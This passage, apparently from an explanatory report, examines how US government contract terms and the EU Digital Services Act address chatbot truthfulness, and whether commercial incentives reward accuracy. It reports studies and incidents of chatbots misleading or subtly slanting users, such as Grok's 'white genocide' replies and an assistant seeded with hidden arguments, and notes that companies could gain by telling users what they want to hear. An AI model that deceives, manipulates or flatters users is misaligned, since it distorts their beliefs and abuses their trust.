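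The GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, softened its contract terms after companies objected. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the critics of an earlier draft, and the phrase "unbiased AI principles" was one point of dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that phrase and the ban on embedding partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Its "reasonable efforts" requirement resembles the negligence standard in *Truthful AI*, since both depend on whether a developer could have avoided the error.

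The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for truthfulness, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend a model at any time. This partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, but it gives officials wide discretion over what counts as a failure. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful. Grok's "white genocide" replies stopped within two days, so a report of a similar incident could arrive after it was over.

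The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers systems that process government data. The clause therefore doesn't protect someone who asks the public version of the same chatbot about the moon landing. The executive order is also deliberately limited to government purchasing, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work.

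European law covers the public versions, but it regulates risks rather than the truth of each answer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest category for search engines (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The resulting duties include independent audits and access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is less clear how far these duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

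OpenAI must assess risks including harm to elections, fundamental rights and public security, according to PPC Land (2026). These categories clearly cover a false answer about a voting deadline but may not cover one about the moon landing. PPC Land puts the compliance deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May (2026) put it in January 2027. No audit under these rules has therefore yet shown whether they make ChatGPT more accurate.

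### Whether accuracy pays

Companies have a commercial reason to appear truthful. Musk markets Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as objective by default. But customers can reward accuracy only if they notice errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants became harder to mislead only when researchers told them the AI had been wrong. People in the bunking experiments gave the misleading AI higher ratings.

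Trust also grows with ordinary use. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues introduced hidden arguments about basic income, participants' average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a larger increase than in their trust in AI in general. Familiarity may therefore lead users to trust a company, which can later misuse that trust. Misuse has some commercial cost, but users were only slightly less willing to recommend the slanted assistant.

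Political loyalty could weaken the incentive further. Renault and colleagues found a party split between Grok and Perplexity, which may suggest that people choose chatbots that share their politics. If they do, a company could gain customers by telling them what they want to hear, and each side would hear different errors. The usage data can't show that politics drives the choice, because people may choose a chatbot for its price or because it is built into an app they already use. Only 8 percent of Americans told Pew they used chatbots for election information, so politics is probably a minor reason for most people's choice.

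AI companies are likely to profit most from accuracy where mistakes harm users and are easy to notice. A programmer finds out that a chatbot's code is wrong when the program fails, and may switch to a competitor. Someone who leaves a conversation with a false belief about the moon landing may never find out, and so may have no reason to cancel their subscription.
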